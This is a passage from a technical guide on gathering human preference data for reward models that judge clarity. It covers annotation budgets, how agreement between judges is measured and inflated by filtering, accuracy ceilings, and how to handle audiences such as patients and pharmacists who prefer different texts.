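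Edited pairs need the same check. Using an automatic measure of similarity, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that about 30% of edits other than deletions changed the meaning, although they admit that the cut-off was fuzzy. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the fact that a woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. A story may need that sort of detail, but an editor who did the same to medical advice would be adding a claim.

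Matching takes extra work, and it also removes differences in content from the training pairs. Part of writing clearly is deciding what to leave out, and a reward model trained only on matched pairs doesn't learn to judge that. It will also have to score answers with different content during policy training. One solution is to add some unmatched pairs in which an expert has confirmed that the shorter answer leaves out nothing the reader needs.

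### How many comparisons are enough

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that the number of judgements needed depended heavily on the task. For cheerful or descriptive prose, 5,000 were enough. In each judgement, a person chose the best of four short continuations. People preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 judgements instead made almost no difference.

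For "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries. The model trained on them copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time with Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but the instructions didn't cover copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

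They suspected that the labellers had also taken a shortcut by checking whether sentences appeared in the source, which is quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true. This would help explain why labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because nobody observed how the labellers worked.

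Judges of clarity might adopt a rule of thumb, such as always choosing the text with shorter sentences. Collecting more of their choices would only reinforce that rule in the reward model. It is better to include pairs where the rule picks the worse text, such as a clear ibuprofen warning and the same warning chopped into fragments, and to check which judges get them wrong.

Ziegler and colleagues had trouble controlling the quality of judgements about summaries because they collected comparisons while the policy was training. By the time they identified a poor labeller, the reward model had sometimes already learned from that person's choices. They recommended collecting judgements in batches instead, which gives a developer time to check each batch before training on it and paying for more.

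### A worked budget

Their model was small by current standards and its texts were short, so 5,000 is not a rule, but it does suggest that a first collection of several thousand pairs is reasonable. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 health questions and prepares four matched answers to each. Four answers make six possible pairs, which gives 6,000 pairs in total. With three judges per pair, the developer needs 18,000 judgements. About 7% of the teachers who finished the CLEAR task failed its quality checks, so the developer should plan to collect roughly 19,300. The developer should adjust the number of judges per pair after learning how often judges agree.

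The CLEAR teachers spent an average of 101 seconds on each pair, including pauses, and read about 360 words. At that pace they earned just under $18 an hour, close to what Bansal and colleagues paid. For two answers of 150 words and a short question, 90 seconds is a fair estimate. The editing row below uses the LAMP rates. The times and the pharmacist's rate of $60 an hour are assumptions.

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Hours | Cost |
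| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist lists and checks the facts | 1,000 questions | 10 | 167 | $10,000 |
| Pharmacist checks answers against the list | 4,000 answers | 3 | 200 | $12,000 |
| Judges choose the clearer answer | 19,300 judgements | 1.5 | 483 | $8,700 |
| Writers edit a sample of answers | 500 answers | 7.2 | 60 | $2,000 |
| Total | | | 910 | $32,700 |

Judging accounts for more than half the hours but only about a quarter of the cost. Using five judges per pair instead of three would add about $5,800, much less than the developer spends on making sure the answers match.

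Writing four answers per question keeps that cost down. With only two answers each, 6,000 pairs would need 6,000 lists of facts and 12,000 checks, and the pharmacist's bill would rise from $22,000 to $96,000. But a reward model learns less from six pairs about ibuprofen than from six pairs about different drugs. The other way to save is to choose easier subjects. Questions like why ice floats don't need a pharmacist, and if the checkers earned $18 an hour, the bill would fall from $22,000 to $6,600.

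## Measuring how far judges agree

A single judge's choice may reflect inattention or personal habit as much as the text. When several judges see the same pair of answers, a developer can count how often they agree. That count needs to be corrected for chance, because judges who picked without reading would also agree some of the time.

### Correcting for chance

The most common correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges reached:

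κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agreed. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each chose at random but still picked each option as often as they really did. Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers in random left-right order, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, both would pick left on 25 pairs and right on 25, on average, so Pₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 70 pairs, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

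On a rating scale, plain kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same size of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the gap between the ratings, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Quadratic weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with chance, but works for any number of judges.

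The verbal labels for these numbers are unreliable. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) calls an alpha between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", while *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) calls the same range "moderate".

### Agreement in HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators in the United States and had at least three of them rate each response. If the helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. Each annotator rated both responses to a prompt in succession, which made it easier to give the better one a higher score.

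Agreement on the first ratings was low. The team and its vendor then clarified the guidelines, kept only the three ratings per response that agreed best, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, they dropped any pair in which the helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than two points. In total, they discarded about half the annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses. The middle three columns below give weighted kappa at each stage.

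| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | After final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The final filter was based only on helpfulness, and its effect on the other attributes depended on how closely they follow helpfulness. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for correctness, 0.04 for coherence and 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The filter therefore explains some of the lead correctness has over coherence, although correctness was already well ahead.

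Filtering can raise kappa much more than this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses. Annotators chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Kappa was 0.49 before filtering. The researchers then kept the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.84, and also dropping pairs with an average score close to zero raised it to 0.88.

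The filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.84 without changing any judgements. Annotators who chose at random would also show high agreement after this kind of filtering. With five annotators, at least three must favour the same response, and their scores can't be more than two points apart, so the two-point rule would never remove a pair. With only three random annotators, the rule would remove about 72% of the pairs, but weighted kappa on the rest would be about 0.8. The HelpSteer2 comparisons may well be good data, but the raw 0.49 is better evidence of that than the 0.84.

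The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.89 that *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators. The paper credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but we cannot tell from the kappa how much each contributed. It also measures agreement on overall preference, not clarity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the pairs that had been removed from HelpSteer2 for high disagreement. They calculated a kappa of 0.39 for the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. Agreement on this difference is harder to reach than agreement on each score separately, so the restored pairs don't explain all of the drop from 0.79. For MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair, kappa was 0.27. A developer should calculate kappa before discarding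 any pairs and report it alongside any figure for the filtered data.

### Why agreement on coherence was low

Kappa can be low partly because judges who give most answers the same label would often agree by chance. Suppose two judges label 100 answers "clear" or "unclear", each calls 95 of them clear, and they agree on 92. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* reports percentage agreement instead of kappa because nearly all the ratings were 1 on a four-point scale.

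Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 have a similar problem. They average 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness. If annotators use the scale in the same way, the average squared gap between two ratings expected by chance is twice the variance, or about 3.2 for correctness and 0.84 for coherence. Given the final kappas, the actual average squared gaps are about 0.67 for correctness and 0.48 for coherence, so two annotators typically differ by about 0.8 and 0.7 points. The standard deviations are probably for averages of three ratings, which vary less than individual ratings. Correcting for this raises the typical difference to about 0.9 points for both attributes.

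On either calculation, annotators were no further apart on coherence than on correctness. Kappa was lower for coherence because the responses differed less in coherence, so the 0.43 is poor evidence that people have conflicting ideas of it. The low kappa is still a problem for training, since a reward model can't learn much from scores that vary as much between annotators as between responses.

One remedy for low kappa is to collect responses that differ more in clarity. Another is to ask judges to choose between two responses, which can reveal differences that scores miss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Randomizing which response appears on the left also balances the left and right choices, so that neither dominates and lowers kappa.

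Vague definitions probably explain part of the very low first kappa for coherence, 0.17. Kappa rose to 0.39 after the improvements, but these combined clearer guidelines with the removal of outlying ratings, so the effect of each is unknown. Other projects also suggest that definitions matter. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports agreement near zero when annotators rated summaries on fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, which they had trouble telling apart. Its researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

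Even with better instructions, judges may still agree less on qualities such as coherence than on qualities they can check. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, alpha for coherence rose from 0.43 to 0.73 in a second round of rating, but it was still the lowest alpha among seven qualities. Alpha for faithfulness, which raters could check against the source reviews, reached 0.86.

Judges may also have different tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a slight difference or none. In a sample of these disagreements, verbosity was a likely cause in 44% of pairs, format in 32%, errors in 24% and an underspecified prompt in 22%. Some pairs had more than one likely cause.

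Complexity played a part in 10% of cases. In one MultiPref example, a user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks what it means. One answer uses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other describes the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. Which is clearer depends on what the user already knows, and the prompt contains only a hint of that.

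The researchers inferred these causes from reading the pairs, and their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. They were also explaining overall preferences. Describing the reader to judges and asking them to ignore harmless differences in length should prevent some of this disagreement. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared scientific texts with versions edited by a language model found most of the questions hard because they were subjective, but did not find clarity hard to judge. That is encouraging, although people who find a question easy can still disagree on the answer.

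A developer can check whether judges disagree because of taste or carelessness by showing them some of the same pairs a week later with the sides swapped. Judges who often reverse their own choices are either careless or comparing texts that are too close to tell apart. If they stick to their choices but still disagree with one another, their preferences probably do differ. Those preferences may vary between groups of readers, such as patients and pharmacists, in which case a larger mixed group of judges won't resolve the disagreement.

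### When judges agree on the wrong thing

Judges can agree closely without answering the question they were asked. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had each of 1,600 news summaries rated by five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation. The judges scored coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, so picking judges by agreement alone would have favoured the crowd workers.

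Yet the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The crowd workers gave each summary similar scores for all four qualities, probably because their overall impression of it influenced every score. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" but got its facts right. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. For coherence, the experts gave 5.0 to a well-written summary of the same story and 2.7 to another with confusing pronouns and factual errors, while the crowd gave them 3.4 and 3.2.

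The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of the rise must come from corrected mistakes, but some may come from experts deferring to the majority. They still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) still finds a gap between crowd workers and other human annotators. It compares crowd workers and language models with human coders on samples of text from 14 papers. The crowd workers' average alpha with the human coders was 0.20, lower than the models' 0.33.

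The intended reader is the final authority on clarity, not an expert on summarisation. But a crowd worker who answers every question with an overall impression of the text isn't reporting clarity. A developer can check for this by including pairs of texts whose winner is known in advance.

Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, built a ranking of this kind by removing more and more requirements from a writing prompt, so that each answer should meet fewer of the original requirements than the one before. Human rankings matched the expected order with a correlation of 95.7 out of 100. Checking requirements is easier than judging clarity, but the same method can be used for clarity. For example, a careful judge should reject the version of the ibuprofen warning that replaces the drug names with pronouns.

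### What more judges buy

Suppose every pair has one answer that really is clearer, and each judge finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two judges agree 70% of the time, the probability p that each is right is about 0.82. That level of agreement is realistic, since *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier figures of 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries. The majority of three judges is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 91%, and the majority of five with probability about 95%.

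In the earlier budget of 6,000 pairs, moving from three judges to five would reduce the expected number of wrong labels from about 530 to 280. Giving every pair two more judges would cost about $5,800, but two more can't change the majority when the first three agree. The first three will disagree on about 45% of pairs, so sending only those to two more judges gives the same majorities for about $2,600.

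This all assumes that each pair has a single right answer. Suppose instead that 40% of pairs have an obvious winner and that readers split evenly on the other 60%. Two judges will again agree 70% of the time, but the majority choice on an evenly split pair is random, however many judges vote. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives a real example of such a pair, two summaries that received 11 votes each.

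A developer can't tell which situation they are in with only three judges per pair. With two options, if two judges agree 70% of the time on average, all three will agree on 55% of pairs in both situations. With five judges, all five would agree on about 36% of pairs if each pair has a right answer and 44% in the evenly split case. A trial with five judges on about 500 pairs would usually be enough to tell these two apart, though real data is likely to fall somewhere between them.

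### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer that judges chose. When the judges' label is wrong, a reward model that picks the clearer answer loses a point for it. Disagreement between judges therefore limits the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach on the test:

| Judges per test pair | Ceiling if every pair has a right answer | Ceiling if 60% of pairs split readers evenly |
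| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 91% | 70% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% |

A reward model that scores 75% against single judges may thus be much better than it looks, or may already have gone past the highest score it could expect on new pairs. If each pair has a right answer and the model's mistakes are independent of the judges', a developer can estimate the true accuracy a from the measured accuracy m:

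m = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If m is 0.75 and p is 0.82, a is about 0.9. *TripScore* (2025) applies a version of this correction to judgements of travel plans with three possible outcomes, which raises the agreement from a measured 60.3% to an estimated 68.9%.

Such corrections can make a reward model look better than it is. If the judges and the reward model both tend to favour the shorter answer, they will often make the same mistakes, and the test will count these as successes. Testing only on pairs where the judges agreed also raises the score, because it removes the hard cases.

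The ceiling is hard to estimate for a single pair when there are few judges. If 80% of readers prefer answer A, three judges will be unanimous 52% of the time, making it look as if all readers agree. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels, which also often come from only a few annotators.

Extra judges are probably more useful for test pairs than for training pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs had no effect on reward-model performance up to a point, whereas every wrong label in a test set distorts the measured accuracy. But those swaps were random. If most judges share a bias, such as favouring the shorter answer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more judges will only make the wrong label look more certain.

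## When audiences want different text

More judges cannot settle a split between patients who want one text and pharmacists who want another.

### What pooling does to two groups

Suppose judges compare the plain answer about ibuprofen and warfarin with the technical one. Patients choose the plain answer 80% of the time and pharmacists 30% of the time. If 60% of the judges are patients, the plain answer wins this share of the comparisons:

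0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the score gap d that fits a winning share P:

d = ln( P / (1 − P) )

| Readers | Plain answer wins | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 80% | 1.39 |
| Pharmacists | 30% | −0.85 |
| Pool of both | 60% | 0.41 |

The pooled gap of 0.41 is too small for patients and has the wrong sign for pharmacists. Collecting ten times as many judgements from the same pool would make this estimate more precise, but would not bring it closer to either group's own gap.

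The mix of judges also determines which answer scores higher, even when the texts and the readers' preferences stay the same. With 40% patients the two answers tie, and with 20% the gap becomes −0.41, so the reward model favours the technical answer for everybody. A developer who recruits judges from a general crowd-work site may never have chosen this proportion.

Training then exaggerates the pool's preference. Training a policy fully on the KL-penalised reward multiplies its odds of writing one answer rather than the other by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0.41 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 60. A policy that wrote the plain answer half the time before training writes it about 98% of the time afterwards, although 40% of the pool's choices were for the other answer.

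Giving everyone the plain answer matches 60% of the pool's choices. Giving patients the plain answer and pharmacists the technical one matches 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 76%. There is a gain only because these invented groups prefer opposite answers. If the pharmacists were indifferent and chose each answer half the time, the plain answer would win 68% of the pooled comparisons, and pharmacists would lose nothing by getting it. So before adopting a remedy, a developer needs to know whether real audiences prefer opposite texts or only differ in how much they care.

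### Readers who know the subject and readers who don't

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, tested this with summaries of ten research papers that were popular on Reddit's science forum. A science writer summarised each paper for a high-school student and again for a college-educated adult, then put together a third version for researchers using sentences from the paper itself. On Mechanical Turk, 199 people each read three summaries, one at each level, and rated them from 1 to 5. They also rated their familiarity with each topic from 1 (had never heard of it) to 5 (had written research papers on it).

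People new to a topic rated the plainest version 1.49 points easier to read than the researchers' version, and were 1.16 points more confident that they understood it. The most familiar readers rated all three versions about the same, but they left about 0.7 more of the five sections unopened in the plainest version. August and colleagues suggest that these readers may have lost interest or felt talked down to. Across the studies, readers skipped the section on a paper's limitations most often, but it made up only 25% of skipped sections, compared with 20% if skips were spread evenly.

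In these ratings, plain text helped one audience more than the other, but neither rejected it. This conflict is milder than the one between the invented patients and pharmacists. The evidence about knowledgeable readers is thin, though, because only 26 of the study's 597 familiarity ratings were a 4 and none was a 5.

A second study, with 191 people and summaries from GPT-3, may not fill the gap even though 54 of its 573 familiarity ratings were a 5, because some of the supposed researchers were probably clicking through. The study dropped the requirement that workers hold Mechanical Turk's "master" status, and 12 people reported technical trouble or cheating. Participants ticked the box asking for the original paper 53% of the time, compared with 15% in the first study. A practising pharmacist may well react more strongly against plain text than anyone in these studies did.

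In a third study, with 203 people, August and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain details instead of dropping them. The plainest summaries kept about 98% of the information in the researchers' version, compared with 48% for the science writer's plainest summaries. They were also about 1,000 words long, twice the length of the researchers' version. People new to a topic still found them easier to read than the researchers' version, but by only 0.36 points. The participants and the writing differed between studies, so the comparison with the first study's 1.49 points is loose, but it suggests that much of what newcomers liked in that study was having less to read. When both answers contain the same facts, as in content-matched pairs, audiences may differ less than they did in the first study.

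### People with intellectual disabilities and simplification experts

Experts often judge simplified text on behalf of its intended readers. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 3,009 pairs of simplified German sentences from both groups: 15 people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities and four experts in simplification. Every pair had at least one judge from each group. Both texts in a pair simplified the same sentence of Austrian news and came from the same language model. A person chose the two from 20 attempts, looking for good versions that simplified the sentence in different ways.

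The researchers made the task as simple as they could. A coordinator read the instructions aloud and worked through examples, and participants then pressed a button under whichever of two texts they understood better. Both groups saw some pairs twice.

The experts repeated their own choices with a kappa between 0.38 and 0.76. For the ten readers with disabilities whose repeat choices were available, kappa ranged from −0.05 to 0.30 and averaged about 0.07. As a group, these readers chose the right-hand text 63% of the time, even though sides were assigned at random.

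With choices this inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the groups wanted different texts. Suppose each person has a fixed preference for every pair and reports it with probability p. Kappa for repeated choices is then (2p − 1)², so p is about 0.63 for the average reader with a disability and 0.88 for the average expert. If the two groups had identical preferences, their choices would still match only about 60% of the time:

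0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.12 ≈ 0.60

A developer who sees two groups agree on 60% of pairs should work out this figure before concluding that they have different tastes.

The low consistency has at least two possible explanations. The texts may have been too alike, since both were already simplified, and the experts may have noticed differences that didn't matter to the readers. Or the task itself may have been hard. Gao and colleagues note that people with intellectual disabilities may struggle to express their opinions clearly. Pairing an original news sentence with its simplification would help distinguish them. If readers reliably choose the simplification, they can do the task, and the earlier pairs were probably too close.

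To keep the task simple, the readers with disabilities didn't see the original sentences, so they couldn't notice mistakes in the simplifications. In one example from the study, the original calls a politician the former treasurer of "the association". One simplification changes the association to his party, and the other calls him a former member of parliament, which the original does not. Readers can say which simplification is easier to understand, but someone else has to check both against the original.

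### Second-language readers

August and colleagues excluded non-native English speakers, so their results don't cover second-language readers, who may want a particular level of difficulty rather than the easiest possible text. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that rewrite Russian for the levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which run from A1 for beginners to C2. One of its manual ratings is negative if a text lacks the grammar expected at the target level and positive if the grammar is too advanced. Beginner's Russian therefore gets a bad rating if the target reader is intermediate.

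This makes sense for someone reading to learn Russian, but less so for the same person reading a medicine leaflet, who just needs to know what to take. The paper also relies mainly on a complexity score from another model, which can show that a text is at the target level but not that learners like it.

Native speakers can also find a text too easy. August and colleagues cite a study by Silvagnoli and colleagues in which most people preferred summaries of medium complexity and found the plainest ones too simple. A reward model can learn to prefer medium complexity only if its training pairs include texts that are too easy as well as texts that are too hard.

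### Splits within one audience

Describing the reader will not settle every disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found disagreements over length and layout, but also some that reflected personal taste and others about refusals, including which of two refusals was better.

Two patients who know equally little about warfarin can want different formats, one a list and the other a paragraph. The first patient can ask the policy for a list. Training separate reward models for patients and pharmacists would not help these two, because both are patients.

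### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to recruit the readers the text is for. Getting the same number of judgements as in the earlier budget from pharmacists paid $60 an hour would add about $29,000 to its total of $32,700. Gao and colleagues paid their readers with disabilities €10 an hour. In the final round these readers judged about 60 pairs an hour, compared with 180 for the experts, so each judgement cost only about €0.17 before paying the coordinator. But if each choice reflects a reader's stable preference 63% of the time, the majority of five independent choices by that reader would match the preference only about 73% of the time.

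The simplest way to use judgements from several audiences is to describe the reader in the prompt. The reward model can then score the plain answer 1.39 higher than the other answer for a patient and 0.85 lower for a pharmacist. It still learns from both groups the preferences they share, such as disliking an "it" that could refer to either drug. The training data has to include pairs on which the audiences disagree, because otherwise the reward model can predict the judgements just as well without using the description.

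The policy also needs information about the reader. Many users will ask about ibuprofen without describing themselves, and without a description the reward model applies the average preference of its judges. The developer should therefore choose a default reader instead of letting the mix of recruited judges determine it.

A third option is to train one reward model per audience. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) first trained a general reward model on public preference data, then fine-tuned copies of it for particular fields, so each field needed less data of its own. Fine-tuning for one field can damage what the model learned about general preferences. The paper found two ways to limit this damage: using more varied general data, and also training the reward model to reproduce the preferred answers.

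The preferences were simulated, however. ChatGPT answered 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four fields, such as business or academia, and the researchers assumed that people in each field would prefer their field's answer, without asking any of them to choose. A reward model can do well on such data by recognising how ChatGPT imitates an academic, which may have little to do with what academics find clear.

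Separate models also need separate tests and enough data for every group, and a reader can belong to more than one group. A pharmacist, for example, may be reading in a second language. Gao and colleagues avoided more detailed profiles and worked only at the group level because, they argue, building profiles of people with intellectual disabilities is unethical and, in many jurisdictions, illegal.

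Developers can also mix models. In "Personalized Soups" (2023), Jang and colleagues trained separate policies for different preferences, including one for the reader's level of expertise, and then averaged their parameters. New combinations need no further training, which helps with readers who fall between two groups. Averaging the patients' and pharmacists' scores equally gives a gap of 0.27, or a 57% chance of choosing the plain answer. That might describe a nurse quite well, but for a patient or a pharmacist it brings back the pooling problem. Averaging parameters is also not the same as averaging scores, so developers have to test each mixture on its intended readers.

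August and colleagues recommend giving readers some control, such as a dial for complexity. This avoids guessing who the readers are, but readers don't always know which level would serve them best.

### How well reward models follow a stated preference

Existing reward models only partly follow a described preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one task, the prompts include a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. For each prompt, the reward model should score the matching answer highest.

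The best reward model picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time (50% by chance). No model picked the best of all four answers more than 49% of the time (25% by chance). The most accurate reward model did worst on mathematics and code, where it judged 66% of pairs correctly, perhaps because explanations in those subjects vary less in style.

Rewording the request often changed how the answers were ranked. Across three wordings of the same request, the most accurate reward model kept the four answers in the same order only 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four answers at once, was about as accurate but kept the same order only 16% of the time. So a patient who writes "I'm not a doctor" could get a different ranking from one who writes "please keep it simple".

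Zhou and Li's results also give a reason to train a separate reward model. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 was right on 63% of pairs, compared with 55% for a model with the same base trained with direct preference optimisation. However, all the test data is synthetic, and no readers chose between the answers. The reward models had mostly learned general preferences, so one trained on pairs labelled by audience might do considerably better.

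*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers the preferences of individual users instead of styles. For each of 2,830 questions, one answer covers the points that a particular user wanted and the other avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72% to 76% correct depending on the subject.

These scores are weak evidence about personalisation, because the reward models got no information about the user in the main test. They could still score above chance because the answers users wanted were also somewhat better in general. Human raters gave those answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others.

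When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. When they trained another model to turn those questions into a list of points the user would want, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. This suggests that a short note such as "knows what an INR is" would help a reward model judge clarity more than a transcript of all the patient's past questions. But the benchmark tests which points an answer covers, not how easy it is to read, so this suggestion needs its own test.

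Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score well on their benchmark produce better policies. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the policies trained on them, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.37. For a test set based on PRISM, a 2024 collection of feedback from people in many countries, the correlation was 0.14. They describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of what a reward model will do in training, but with only six models, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance.

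### Testing whether one audience's judgements work for another

To find out whether an audience needs its own reward model, a developer can test each audience's model on every audience's held-out pairs. All the audiences should judge the same pairs. The developer trains each model from the same starting point on the same number of pairs, and sets aside some questions so that no model trains on any answers to them.

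Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, ran this kind of test on taste in research ideas. Two PhD students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of ratings. They trained on ideas from 320 research requests and tested on ideas from another 80. Each row below covers one student and shows how often each of the five reward models put two ideas in the same order as that student did.

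| Held-out ratings | Trained on student 1 | Trained on student 2 | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Student 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% |

For student 1, the other student's reward model did nearly as well as student 1's own, and with only 80 held-out requests the difference could be chance. For student 2, using the other student's model lowered accuracy by about five points. Accuracy fell much further for both students with reward models trained on a language model's ratings, and the one trained on Haiku's ratings got fewer than half of student 2's pairs right. These results come from two PhD students, who are far more alike than a patient and a pharmacist, and they concern research ideas rather than explanations. They are still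 a reason not to ask a language model to play the patient without checking its choices against those of real patients.

Reward models should be compared only within a row, because the highest measured accuracy they can reach differs by audience. For single choices by the readers with disabilities in Gao and colleagues' study, that limit would be only about 63%. If every reward model scores low in a row, including the one trained for that audience, the likely cause is noisy labels or pairs that are too close, rather than an unusual audience.

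A serious conflict between audiences can also have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose the majority of patients and the majority of pharmacists prefer different texts in 10% of pairs, and each judge agrees with their own group's majority 80% of the time. If a model always predicts the pharmacists' majority choice but is tested on patients' judgements, its overall accuracy is only six points lower than if it always predicted the patients' majority choice. On the pairs where the groups disagree, however, its accuracy is 20% instead of 80%. A held-out set of 500 pairs would contain about 50 of these, enough to detect the drop. The developer should report accuracy on these pairs separately, and use one set of judgements to identify them and another to measure accuracy.

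The test should also include a pooled reward model and one that gets a description of the reader. If the pooled model does as well for each audience as that audience's own model, the developer can use it for everyone. If only the model with the description does as well, the developer can use that one instead of maintaining several. Separate models are worth maintaining when both alternatives do clearly worse.

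The trained policies need the same test, because a small difference in scores can grow into a large difference in writing. Gu and colleagues had each of the three language models compare ideas from the policy trained on its ratings with ideas from each of the other two policies. In all six comparisons, the model more often chose ideas from its own policy. A test of clarity would have patients and pharmacists each compare explanations from both policies, without knowing which policy wrote which.

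## Testing whether readers understand the text they prefer

When patients choose between explanations from two policies, their choices show which explanations they find clearer, but not whether they know what to do after reading them. A patient might pick the plain answer about ibuprofen and warfarin, say it was easy to understand, and still take ibuprofen because she thought "unless your doctor has told you to" referred to the warfarin her doctor prescribed.

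When readers rate how comprehensible a text is, they give an opinion, which is easy to mistake for a measure of their comprehension. *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* has a section headed "Reading Comprehension", in which ten readers rated consent forms before and after language models rewrote them. The average rating for comprehensibility rose from 2.93 to 3.76 with GPT-5's versions.

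### Ways to measure comprehension

Testers usually check understanding by asking questions about the text. If they take the text away first, a patient may answer wrongly because she misunderstood it or only because she forgot it. If she can still see the text, memory matters less, but she can sometimes find the answer by matching words. Questions with the text in view suit a leaflet, which she can reread at home, but advice she has to remember at the pharmacy is better tested with the text taken away.

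A comprehension test covers only what the tester thought to ask. Someone who has taken warfarin for ten years may already know the answers, so a few people should answer the questions without reading the text. Questions can also be too easy. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues tested 18 readers with intellectual disabilities and 18 without on twelve German texts (*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, 2024). For 25 of the 48 questions, every reader without disabilities who saw the question answered it correctly, so those questions could not show which version of a text was easier for those readers.

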